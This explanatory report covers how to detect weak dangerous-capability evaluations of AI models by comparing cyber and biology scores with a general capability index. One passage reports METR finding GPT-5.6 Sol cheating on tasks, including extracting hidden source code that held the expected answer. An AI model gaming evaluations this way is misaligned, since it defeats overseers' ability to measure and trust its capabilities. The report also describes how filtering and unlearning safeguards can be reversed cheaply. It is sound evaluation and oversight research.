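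Several small limits on elicitation could together lower a score enough to trigger a flag. If a developer allowed one attempt instead of ten and also set a low spending limit, the score might fall by about 1.4 logits, assuming the two losses add. The combined loss may be smaller, because a model that reaches its spending limit early in every attempt gains less from extra attempts.

The table doesn't show how common each shortfall is in developers' reports. Researchers are more likely to publish a comparison when elicitation made a difference, and the largest gains from better agents date from 2024, when some testers still allowed only a single written answer. If developers now routinely use agents with tools, their remaining shortfalls probably come more often from small budgets and too few attempts, which the check is least able to detect.

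## Where do the tests stop responding to capability?

A dangerous-capability test measures ability only over a limited range, between its floor and its ceiling. A model that solves nearly every task can improve a great deal without scoring much higher, and a model that solves none may be close to its first success or far from it. If weak elicitation lowers a model's performance by 1 logit, a score of 50% falls by 23 percentage points, but a score of 99% falls by less than 2 points and a score of 1% by less than 1. The four-step check could catch that loss in the middle of the scale and miss it at either end.

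### How the scale flattens

In the logistic model behind the ECI, the expected score *p* rises with capability at a rate of *αp*(1 − *p*), where *α* is the test's slope. The rate is 0.25*α* at a score of 50% and 0.0475*α* at 95%, about a fifth as much. With the slope of 0.15 per ECI point from the earlier worked example, a gain of 5 ECI points raises a score of 50% to 68%, but a score of 95% only to 97.6%. On a test of 40 tasks, the second gain is about one more solved task.

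Luck on individual tasks also adds more error, in logits, when scores are near 0% or 100%. With 40 tasks, the sampling error, 1/√(*np*(1 − *p*)), is 0.32 logits at a score of 50% and 0.73 at 95%. The error at 95% is larger than the 0.45 to 0.6 logits that seemed plausible for all sources of error together.

Scores near a test's maximum give less precise estimates of capability. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a score of 50% implies an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75 points, according to a calculation with Epoch AI's public code. A score of 95% implies an ECI of 176, give or take 4 points. The margin is five times wider at 95% because the curve relating scores to ECI is a fifth as steep there.

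The calculation assumes that scores scatter by the same number of percentage points across the scale. Real scores scatter less near the ends, so the margin of 4 points may be too wide. The margins could also be too narrow, because the two estimates together imply a scatter of only about 4 points, whereas Ho and colleagues found a typical error of 10 across their benchmarks. The ratio between the margins is more reliable than either margin.

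### Ceilings below 100%

Even a perfect model may be unable to score 100%, because benchmarks contain mistakes. Epoch AI notes that faults such as incorrect problem statements can make the highest scores impossible or a matter of chance. It therefore lowers the maximum score for two tests in its Cyber-ECI.

One such test is CyberGym, which gives a model descriptions of 1,507 known vulnerabilities and asks for code that crashes the affected program. Epoch AI found about 5% of the descriptions too vague, so it put the highest achievable score at 95%, though it suspects the true limit is lower. The instructions don't make clear that the model must use the described flaw, and Anthropic reports that leading models cause a crash more than 95% of the time when any flaw counts. Some failures may therefore be crashes caused by a different flaw.

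The other is ExploitGym, with the maximum of 65% described earlier. The Cyber-ECI barely changes if we assume any maximum of 50% or more, but a prediction for ExploitGym depends heavily on the maximum. A raw score of 60% has a logit of 0.4 and looks unremarkable, but it is 92% of the achievable 65%, which gives a logit of 2.5. An analyst who ignored the lower maximum might predict an unreachable 85% for a strong model and flag its developer when the model scored lower.

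Ceilings can also be roughly estimated from the scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fitted growth curves to the best score to date on each of several benchmarks. The fitted ceilings were 94% for MMLU, 92% for GPQA Diamond (a subset of GPQA), and 104% for HumanEval, a programming test with a maximum score of 100%. Reading the failed tasks to see which ones are broken is slower but more dependable.

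On the 35 Cybench exercises that Anthropic runs, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 89% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%, according to *Cybench*, a summary of Anthropic's results. Claude Opus 4.6 already scored 100%, so Mythos Preview could only equal it, even if it was more capable. Epoch AI says tests this close to their maximum score are part of the reason Mythos Preview first seemed no better than GPT-5.5.

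### What a zero can show

If a model's true success rate is *p*, it fails all 40 tasks with probability (1 − *p*)⁴⁰. This probability is 5% when *p* is about 7%, so a score of zero is compatible with any true rate from 0 to roughly 7%. A model with a true rate of 5% would score zero about 13% of the time. That score would look the same as a zero from a model with a true rate of 1%, although the two true rates differ by 1.65 logits, or 11 ECI points at a slope of 0.15 logits per point.

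CyScenarioBench has had such a floor. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, a working draft on the test's design, explains that each scenario is a new simulated environment based on the analysis of a real incident. A model may have to move between computers, choose among several routes and deceive simulated employees. Irregular keeps the scenarios private to stop models learning them in training. A run counts only if the model completes the whole scenario.

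Epoch AI collected these scores from developers' reports:

| Model | Developer | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | Meta | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 16.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 29.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 36.7% |

The three Claude scores span 1.1 logits and rank the models. The Meta and Google models both scored zero, so we can't tell which is better at such attacks or how far either is from completing a scenario. We also can't tell whether Meta or Google tested well, because a poor harness would have produced the same zero as a model without the ability.

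Zeros also distort the curve used to predict later models' scores. Suppose a test has a true difficulty of 165 on the ECI scale and a slope of 0.15. Two calibration models with ECI values of 130 and 135 score zero, as models that weak probably would. Two others, at 155 and 160, score 18% and 32%, which match the true curve. The analyst has to replace each zero with some small number to convert the scores to logits.

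| Value entered for each zero | Fitted slope | Fitted difficulty | Expected score at an ECI of 168 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.23 | 163 | 76% |
| 1% | 0.14 | 166 | 57% |
| True curve | 0.15 | 165 | 61% |

The analyst's arbitrary choice of a substitute for zero scores changes the expected score by 19 percentage points. If the analyst enters 0.1%, a properly tested model that scores 61% lies 0.7 logits below its prediction, almost enough for a flag. Fitting the curve to the number of solved tasks with the binomial formula removes the need for a substitute, but the estimate would then depend mostly on the two models that solved something. If every calibration model scored zero, any sufficiently high difficulty would fit equally well.

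### Checking that the scores are comparable

Differences in how developers ran a test can also look like a floor or a ceiling. Google's report calls its benchmark only the "v2" third-party cyber benchmark, which Epoch AI identified as CyScenarioBench. Epoch AI confirmed with Irregular that the companies' numbers were comparable, but could not confirm the details of another test, a private set of web exploits from the security company XBOW.

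A score can be low because the developer ran a harder version of the test. CVE-Bench has 40 web applications with known flaws, but OpenAI runs only 34 of them and gives the model neither the source code nor a description of the flaw. A low score under those conditions shouldn't be compared with a curve fitted to scores from easier conditions.

The token limit matters less when a model clearly can't get any further. For The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, Epoch AI used only runs with a limit of 100 million tokens, except for one GPT-4o run with a limit of 10 million. It accepted that run because the model had stopped making progress long before it reached the limit. A score that has stopped rising with more tokens is better evidence of a real floor than a zero from a single short run.

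### Pass-or-fail scoring and abrupt gains

The scoring rule can create a floor even while a model's underlying skill rises steadily. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, as The Last Ones does, and a model must complete all of them. If the steps are independent and the model succeeds at each 90% of the time, it completes the attack in 3% of runs. At 95% per step it completes 19%, and at 98% it completes 52%. As per-step success rises from 90% to 98%, it gains 1.7 logits, while the completion rate gains 3.4.

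Real steps are not independent, and models can retry or find another route, but the arithmetic still shows why long pass-or-fail tests tend to have steep curves. On a steep curve, scores rise from floor to ceiling over a small range of capability, so the test may be informative for only one or two generations of models. Any error in a model's ECI value also causes a larger error in its predicted score than it would on a shallower curve.

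Partial credit makes the curve shallower. AISI reports the average number of steps completed on its simulated networks, and Epoch AI converts that to a percentage. AISI gave no such average for Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower, the simulated industrial network, so Epoch AI left that result out.

Allowing repeated attempts lifts weak models' scores above zero, but it also lets models reach the maximum score at a lower level of capability. OpenAI gives its models 16 attempts at each of its 15 simulated networks and counts one success as a pass. A model that succeeds in 1% of attempts would pass a network 15% of the time, and one that succeeds in 10% would pass 81% of the time.

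Large gains can also occur without a change in the scoring rule. FrontierCyber is Irregular's test on real, unmodified software and devices, in which a model may have to find a flaw that nobody has reported. Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on the same version of the test:

| Difficulty band | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% | 2.3 |
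| Medium | 15% | 30% | 0.9 |
| Hard | 17% | 39% | 1.1 |
| Elite | 0% | 0% | – |

The gain in logits was more than twice as large on easy challenges as on the others, so a forecast from one band would have failed on another. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026) explains that Irregular assigns the bands before any model attempts a challenge, using features such as the programming language, the number of steps and the strength of the defences. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, so these estimates did not match how difficult the challenges were for that model. An expected score should therefore come from other models' results, not from a test designer's judgement of difficulty.

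### Saturated tests in biology

A test is commonly called saturated when leading models score near its maximum, but *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) notes that researchers have no agreed working definition. Anthropic, for example, described the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) as saturated because its model had exceeded the expert baseline. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, Ho and Berg (2025) said this was probably a mistake. The best score at the time was 43.8%, from OpenAI's o3, which would be near the highest achievable score only if about half the questions were faulty, and they thought that implausible. The distance from the test's maximum matters for a residual, regardless of how experts scored.

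The three public tests that developers used most were WMDP, LAB-Bench and VCT. Ho and Berg judged WMDP and parts of LAB-Bench to be largely saturated by June 2025. LAB-Bench covers general research skills, such as finding errors in laboratory protocols and interpreting figures. On most public multiple-choice tests in the field, models had gone from below the expert baseline in early 2023 to clearly above it. VCT still had room for higher scores in 2026, when SecureBio recorded a new high.

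Almost any leading model should answer nearly every WMDP question correctly, so the high 2024 correlations between WMDP and general capability offer little help with current models. For the same reason, a normal WMDP score is weak evidence that the developer tested the model well on harder biology tasks.

A developer could report a score well below the ceiling on one version of a test that is saturated in another. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that the evaluations reported for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro used an early form of VCT with slightly different questions. The answer format also changes the difficulty. SecureBio recommends asking models to select every correct statement in a list, which is harder for them than choosing one option or writing a free answer. OpenAI turned LAB-Bench's multiple-choice questions about protocols into open-ended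 ones.

A test can also be nearly saturated when models score in the middle of the scale, if it contains many uninformative questions of the kind that Ellison and colleagues found in their biology study for the research organisation RAND. For example, if current models all solve 60 of a test's 100 questions and all fail another 20, only the remaining 20 can separate one model from another. A model that solves 10 of those 20 scores 70% overall. If weak elicitation reduces the 10 to 5, its performance on the informative questions falls by 1.1 logits, but its overall score falls by only 0.2 logits, to 65%.

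Scoring the 20 informative questions separately would recover the signal. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) similarly removes every question on which all models gave the same result before fitting its curves. Outsiders need results for individual questions to do this, but developers usually publish only the total.

### Where a residual can be read

The table shows how the expected score affects the chance of a flag on a test of 40 flawless tasks. The other errors are the same as in the earlier worked example, about 0.43 logits in all, and the threshold is set to flag the lowest 5% of properly tested models. The last two columns give the approximate chance of flagging a model that would have matched its prediction if weak elicitation had not lowered its score by 1 or 2 logits.

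| Expected score | Highest result that triggers a flag | Chance of a flag after losing 1 logit | Chance of a flag after losing 2 logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 0 of 40 | 20% | 55% |
| 25% | 3 of 40 | 35% | 90% |
| 50% | 11 of 40 | 60% | over 99% |
| 75% | 21 of 40 | 55% | over 99% |
| 95% | 34 of 40 | 40% | 98% |
| 99% | 37 of 40 | 10% | 55% |

A check that looks for low scores works worse near the floor of a test than near the ceiling. If the expected score is 5%, even a zero is too ordinary to flag. A model expected to score 95% would fall to about 72% if it lost 2 logits, a drop large enough to notice. Near the ceiling, the check can miss a shortfall if the model is so far above the test's difficulty that it can lose 2 logits and still solve almost everything.

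On 40 tasks, a residual is therefore most useful when the expected score is between about 25% and 95%. With 200 tasks, the range widens to about 5% to 99%. Flawed tasks lower the maximum achievable score, so the analyst should set the upper limit as a percentage of that maximum. On ExploitGym, 95% of the maximum is a raw score of about 62%. The expected score determines whether the test is usable, so the analyst should calculate it before looking at the reported score. Otherwise, a score of 40% from a weakly tested model could make a saturated test look informative.

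Developers and evaluators can keep results within the useful range by replacing tests as models improve, but they may have to do so often. Stanford's AI Index for 2026, quoted in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, warned that tests meant to last for years saturate within months. David Slater, a co-founder of Armadin, which sells AI-based security testing, told Axios that his company had found public cyber benchmarks "totally saturated" by the end of 2025. His description fits older tests better, since Epoch AI found in June 2026 that models still had room to improve on newer ones such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

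A new test has the opposite weakness, because few models have taken it and many of those may have scored zero. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* points out that a changing set of informative benchmarks also complicates comparisons over time. Evaluators can reduce both problems by running the old and new tests on the same models for a while to link the two scales. Tests with several levels of difficulty should need replacing less often, because the harder levels can still separate models that solve everything on the easier ones. AISI reports its capture-the-flag results by difficulty level, and Epoch AI treats each level as a separate benchmark.

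FrontierCyber also gives credit for partial progress. In one example from Help Net Security, Irregular installs an app with a unique name on a phone and asks the model to attack through the browser. If the name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got past the browser's restrictions, even if it never completes the attack. Because real software keeps changing, Irregular freezes the challenges, software versions and scoring rules in a dated snapshot. Scores from different snapshots would need separate curves.

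A saturated test can still provide an easy check on the harness. If a leading model scores 70% on exercises that its peers almost always solve, a problem such as a broken tool or frequent refusals probably lowered the score. A normal score would show only that the harness works on easy tasks, so it can't replace a result on a test that is still difficult for the model.

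## What honest reasons put a model below its expected score?

A model can score far below the prediction even when its developer tests it thoroughly, on a test that still responds to capability. Sometimes the model is worse in the tested field than its general ability suggests, because its developer removed hazardous material from the training data or concentrated on other skills. Other times the model has the ability but the score doesn't reflect it, for example because the model refused many of the questions. An analyst who knows roughly how large each effect is can judge whether a developer's explanation accounts for the residual.

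### Hazardous text left out of training

A language model learns most of its facts in pre-training, so a developer can keep it ignorant of a subject by deleting documents about that subject beforehand. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with biology on models of 6.9 billion parameters. The stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of hazardous topics, about 8% of the pre-training documents.

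The filtered models scored lower than an unfiltered one on multiple-choice questions from WMDP's biology section. They did no better than chance in a harder format, where a model rates each answer without seeing the others. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss on unrelated tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. Such a model's general capability index stays the same, and so does its expected score, so the whole loss appears in the residual.

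The choice of test affects how much of the loss is visible. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions, and the unfiltered model in this study scored only about 50%. A model that had learned that trick could score almost as well without knowing any biology. The usual correction for guessing assumes a score of 25% on a four-option test, so it would be far too small. O'Brien and colleagues therefore used only the 868 questions that other language models couldn't guess from the answer options alone.

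Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar experiment on a medium-sized model in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). They removed material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data, and the model's WMDP score fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, which erased a third of its margin over the 25% expected from guessing. Corrected for guessing, the drop is about 0.45 logits, less than the 0.74 to 0.99 that would trigger a flag. Scores on general tests did not drop significantly, even in ordinary chemistry and biology.

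One of the three filters that Chen and colleagues tried slightly raised the WMDP score, even though it included the classifier that had done best on their sample documents. A developer who attributes a low score to filtered training data therefore has to show that the filter worked.

Finer filters can have much larger effects. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from the training data as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored near chance on two medical exams. When the filter removed individual words and phrases, models predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When it removed whole documents, they did as well as one trained with about 1/30 of the compute. The models filtered by words and phrases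 did slightly worse in biology and no worse in more distant subjects.

The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found the same in models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data and measured how well each model ranked the effects of mutations. From the smallest model to the largest, the rank correlation for viral proteins improved by 0.196 without filtering but only 0.071 with it. The improvement for other proteins was almost identical either way. If text models behave the same way, the residual caused by a filter will grow from one generation to the next, so an analyst can't reuse a correction estimated on an older model.

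The loss also varied within virology. It was largest for retroviruses and close to zero for the family that includes influenza. A filter could therefore lower a model's score on one biology test and barely change it on another.

Filtering can affect a developer's whole line of models. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI reused existing filters to remove hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the data for its open-weight model. Outsiders usually can't estimate the effect, because developers who mention filtering don't say precisely what they removed or how they checked the result, as O'Brien and colleagues point out.

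### Knowledge suppressed after training

Unlearning is further training that aims to make a finished model lose a capability. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filters with an unlearning method called circuit breaking. Circuit breaking lowered multiple-choice biology scores somewhat more than filtering did, but filtering worked slightly better in the harder format. Both methods had little effect on general tests, so they would produce much the same residual.

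O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models a passage containing the answer to each. The filtered models did well because they could still read and reason about text they had never learned. The models with circuit breaking often failed even though the passage contained the answer. Filtering should therefore lower scores on exams more than on practical tasks where a model can look things up, whereas circuit breaking should lower scores on both.

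### Skills that a developer doesn't train

A developer can also keep a capability low by not training for it. ITPro quotes Anthropic as saying it tried to "differentially reduce" cyber capabilities while training Claude Opus 4.7. The blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, describes the model as ahead of Opus 4.6 in general but similar to it in cyber. This pattern is enough to produce a residual. If a model gains 5 ECI points over its predecessor and its cyber score stays the same, it falls 0.75 logits further below its predicted score, at the slope of 0.15 used earlier.

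Anthropic avoided training Claude Opus 5 directly on offensive cyber tasks, according to SecurityWeek. Quartz (2026) reports that on one of Anthropic's own tests, Opus 5 found vulnerabilities 79.4% of the time, compared with 80% for Claude Mythos 5. But Opus 5 turned them into working exploits in only 4 challenges, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. If both models attempted the same challenges, the gap is at least 1.2 logits for exploiting vulnerabilities and about 0.04 for finding them.

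This explanation comes from Anthropic, and nobody has published a comparison with a version of Opus 5 that received the training. A developer that tested exploitation carelessly could report similar numbers. Even without the training, Opus 5 improved on cyber tests, which Anthropic attributes to the model's broader gains.

Specialisation has the same effect, even when safety isn't the motive. If a developer trains a model mostly for programming and office work, high scores on those benchmarks may raise its general index and make its expected virology score too high. The ordinary scatter already includes typical differences of this kind, so specialisation should trigger a flag only when a model is unusually specialised.

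The expected score can also be too low. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. A biology specialist with a low ECI would be expected to score low on biology tests, so a weak test could go unnoticed.

Small models are also likely to score lower than expected. Developers often make them by distillation, training a small model on a larger one's outputs, and they can choose outputs from the tasks customers want most. The small model may then do well on popular benchmarks while lacking rarely used facts about pathogens or chemicals. No published study appears to measure how far distilled models fall below their expected dangerous-capability scores.

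The closest evidence is indirect. O'Brien and colleagues cite an experiment in which distillation on filtered data produced small models that durably lacked a chosen capability, so a distilled model may not have all of its teacher's capabilities. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 is worse at recalling facts than the more expensive Claude Fable 5. This fits the idea that a cheaper model can perform about as well on most tasks but worse on knowledge, although Opus 5 may not be a distilled model.

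### Refusals and substitute models

Refusals lower the score and leave the capability intact. Suppose that a model would get a share *p* of a test right, that it refuses a share *r* of the questions regardless of their difficulty, and that each refusal counts as a failure. Its score is then

(1 − *r*) × *p*.

In the earlier worked example, where the expected score is 68% and the cut-off is 50%, a model would trigger a flag by refusing just over a quarter of the questions. SecureBio saw far higher refusal rates on some of its question sets.

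Some products answer with a weaker model instead of refusing. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but Fable 5 routes certain cyber, biology and chemistry requests to Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). If Fable 5 routed every CyScenarioBench request this way, and Opus 4.8 tried to answer, Fable 5 should score about the same as Opus 4.8, 1.1 logits below Mythos 5. That shortfall would be enough for a flag, even though the transcripts might contain no refusals.

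An analyst therefore has to know whether a reported score was measured before or after the developer added safeguards. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that developers should report both. The score before safeguards shows what a person could do with the model if the safeguards failed, and the score after shows how well the safeguards work. Bowen and colleagues also want governments to require developers to disclose both scores to approved official bodies.

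*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, the accompanying article, illustrates the difference with a case study. The researchers had no access to models without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with WMDP's chemistry questions, which are mild enough not to trigger refusals. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both got 70 to 75% right. The researchers then rewrote the questions as realistic requests for help with a chemical weapon. GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. On a test made of such requests, o1 would have scored far below GPT-4o, although the two had similar knowledge.

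Companies' practices varied in early 2025. OpenAI reported results from both stages for o1, Anthropic reported only on versions of Claude that rarely refused, and Google reported only on Gemini 1.5 with its safeguards. Fitting a single curve to those results would have made Google's model look less capable than it was.

Newer releases still have this problem. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page says that, unless otherwise noted, its scores for Fable 5.2, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 come from runs with safeguards on. An analyst who put all the page's scores into one calibration set would be mixing the effects of capability with those of product policy.

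### Which shortfalls make a model safer

Anyone who gets around the safeguards that make a model refuse has access to its full ability, and people who download an open-weight model can remove some safeguards. The safety value of a low score after mitigation therefore depends on how strong the safeguards are, which the score doesn't measure.

Filtering lasts longer than safeguards added after training because it removes the knowledge itself. O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered models on hazardous-topic text, and the models substantially resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards added after training had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. Circuit breaking wore off quickly even when the new text was unrelated to biology, so a customer could undo it by accident while adapting the model to ordinary work.

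Rathi and Radford likewise found that restoring their largest model took one-thirteenth as much text after unlearning as after their strongest filter. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that unlearning leaves most of the knowledge inside the model and suppresses its use. A test score soon after unlearning may therefore be a poor guide to what the model could do after a little retraining.

Even filtering can be cheap to reverse. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone with suitable data could undo the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100 of computing, and reversing it in their own largest protein model cost at most about $80. Data may be the greater obstacle, since the WMDP questions and texts cost more than $200,000 to produce and truly dangerous material could be harder to assemble.

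It is unclear how much retraining frontier models would need. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed more retraining data relative to the amount they were originally trained on, whereas Rathi and Radford found that they needed less. The largest model in any of these experiments had 6.9 billion parameters.

A low score caused by filtering therefore means different things depending on how the model is released. If users can reach a model only through its developer's service and can't retrain it, they get less help from it. They could still supply the missing text or let the model search for it, but O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the text needs the model less. For an open-weight model, the low score describes the model as released, and a determined user with the right data could raise it by retraining the model.

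### Differences in the measurement

Other shortfalls come from a mismatch between the reported test and the tests behind the prediction. They say nothing about safety.

**The test may exist in several versions.** Anthropic now notes that each company's CyScenarioBench scores come from tasks unique to that company, so differences between the tasks could explain part of a gap between two companies' scores. Epoch AI had earlier found these scores comparable. Tests with similar names can also use different conditions. According to Epoch AI, ExploitBench and ExploitGym both include flaws in the same browser engine, but ExploitBench leaves standard security protections on and gives partial credit, while ExploitGym turns them off and scores pass or fail.

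**The developer may have tested an early checkpoint,** a version of the model saved before training ended. For example, the early version of Mythos Preview was about four months of progress behind the one Anthropic gave to partners. At the pace assumed earlier for the general index, four months is 4 to 6 ECI points, or 0.6 to 0.9 logits at a slope of 0.15. If the index value comes from the final version and the cyber score from the early one, that gap alone could nearly trigger a flag.

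**The evaluation may have had a smaller budget** than the calibration tests. This is under-elicitation even if the developer only wanted to save money, and one purpose of the flag is to prompt questions about it.

**The rule for scoring cheating** can matter more than any of these. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon under three rules for scoring cheating.

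| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The highest value is about 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. At the earlier rate of 4.2 months per doubling for METR's tasks, the choice of scoring rule makes a difference of about 19 months of progress. The Decoder compares the results with Mythos Preview's value of at least 16 hours, which GPT-5.6 Sol falls below under one rule and far exceeds under another.

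None of the three rules measures the model's true ability. Counting cheating as failure makes the score too low if the model could have solved the task honestly, and counting it as success makes the score too high if it could not. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Such tasks are scarce, since only five of the suite's 228 take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. The prompts and task wording can also influence how often a model cheats, so another harness might have produced a different spread.

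METR considers none of the three values robust. It relied instead on OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. METR thus used general capability in place of a measurement that had failed, which is close to the reasoning behind the four-step check.

When computing a residual, the analyst should use the same rule for scoring cheating on the new model and on every model in the calibration set. Even then, a model that cheats unusually often will lose more points than its peers under the standard rule, and could be flagged even though its developer tested it well.

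### The pattern across tests

One low score is seldom enough to identify the cause, but a developer's other results can narrow the possibilities. For instance, low scores on long tasks in every field suggest a small budget, while filtering should lower scores only in the filtered field and closely related ones. The table shows the pattern expected from each cause. The entries for filtering, unlearning, refusals and cheating are based mainly on the experiments above, and most of the others are inferred from how the causes work.

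Weak testing can produce some of the same patterns. A developer that tests carefully in general but puts little effort into biology would report a low score in that domain alone, as could a developer that filtered its training data. Several causes can also affect the same model, making their patterns overlap.

| Cause | What it lowers | Domains | Type of test | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
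| Filtered training data | Capability | Filtered domain, slightly its neighbours | Mainly knowledge; less where the model can look things up | Often a whole line |
| Unlearning | Mostly access to the capability | Targeted domain | Knowledge, and sometimes tasks that supply the facts | Each treated model |
| No training in offensive skills | Capability | Usually one, such as cyber | Mainly agentic | Selected models or product tiers |
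| Refusals or a substitute model | Score | Every domain the safeguards cover | Both | Versions with safeguards on |
| Specialisation in other skills | Capability | Most domains outside the speciality | Depends on the speciality | Often a whole line |
| Distillation for selected tasks | Capability | Potentially all | Mainly knowledge | Small models |
| Different version of the test | Score | One test | Either | All models given that version |
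| Early checkpoint | Capability of the tested version | Potentially all | Both | One model |
| Smaller budget | Score | All | Mainly long agentic tasks | All models given that budget |
| Cheating counted as failure | Score | Any with exploitable tests | Mainly agentic | Models that cheat often |

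## Can open-weight models show what strong elicitation yields?

The check compares a new report with earlier ones, so it can only find developers who tested less hard than the others. If most developers under-elicit, the expected score is too low and weak testing looks normal. Open-weight models may help because outsiders can test them with large budgets and retrain them to stop refusing. OpenAI has done this thoroughly for one model, and government institutes have tested several others with less effort.

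### When every report is low

In the earlier worked example, a properly tested model should score 68%, or 0.75 logits. Suppose every developer in the calibration set tested so weakly that its model lost 1 logit. The fitted curve then moves down by 1 logit, and the expected score falls to −0.25 logits, or 44%. If the new model's developer tested equally weakly, it reports about 44%, which is below the 50% cut-off, and the residual is close to zero. The older reports don't look unusual either, because the curve has moved down with them.

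The cut-off falls to 27%, so a typical model's score would have to drop by about 1.7 logits to trigger a flag. If a careful developer reported 68%, its model would seem unusually good at hacking.

The scores alone aren't enough to tell weak testing from a hard test, and collecting more reports of the same quality doesn't help. With a slope of 0.15 logits per ECI point, weak testing that lowers every score by 1 logit has the same effect on the curve as making the test 6.7 ECI points harder.

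A mixture of good and bad testing is nearly as harmful. If half the reports are 1 logit too low, the curve falls by only 0.5 logits, but the scatter around it grows. The total error rises from 0.45 to about 0.67 logits, which puts the cut-off at 30%.

An analyst could correct the curve by fitting it only to scores from strongly elicited open-weight models, or by keeping the developers' reports and adding the average gain that open-weight models show when testers try harder. In the example, a measured gain of 1 logit would raise the expected score from 44% back to 68%.

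### OpenAI's worst-case study

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous other people could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe training one version to stop refusing and giving others further training in biology or cybersecurity. They wanted to match what a skilled attacker could do with a computing budget of millions of dollars. They compared the resulting models with three other open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3.

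Retraining raised many biology scores substantially. The released model refused to answer long questions about the stages of making a biological threat and scored zero, while the retrained model beat the expert baseline of about 20%. It did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On SecureBio's four tests, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

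The cyber scores hardly changed. On professional-level capture-the-flag exercises, the retrained model gained less than the margin of error and stayed below o3. Every model scored zero on the five simulated networks unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues tried other methods, such as letting the model choose among several possible next steps, and none added more than four percentage points.

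Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gains to fewer refusals and better use of the web browser. Neither could help much in cyber, because the original model never refused those tests and browsing rarely produced anything useful. Its failures were mostly general, such as misjudging time limits or giving up too soon. They estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional set, so more attempts would help only slowly.

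A single correction for weak elicitation would therefore be wrong for at least one of the two fields. The result also suggests that ordinary testing may be good enough for calibration when a model has proper tools and doesn't refuse. That inference rests on one model, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some ability because their training data was limited and their scaffolding was simple.

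In an outside review of the method, METR (2025) asked OpenAI to separate failures caused by refusals from failures caused by lack of ability. It also asked how scores changed with more computation during the test, and OpenAI showed this for one evaluation. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model did not reach the High threshold in either field (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025).

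Wallace and colleagues also made a comparison much like the four-step check. gpt-oss and OpenAI's closed model o4-mini had similar scores on general benchmarks, but OpenAI had halved some of the biology-related data used to train gpt-oss, so Wallace and colleagues expected o4-mini to do better in biology. After they trained both models not to refuse, the two scored about the same in biology. In this case, an open-weight model's biology score was a good estimate of the score of a closed model with similar general capability, although both models came from the same company.

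### Government tests of Chinese models

Most of the strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese companies. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have tested several of them alongside closed models.

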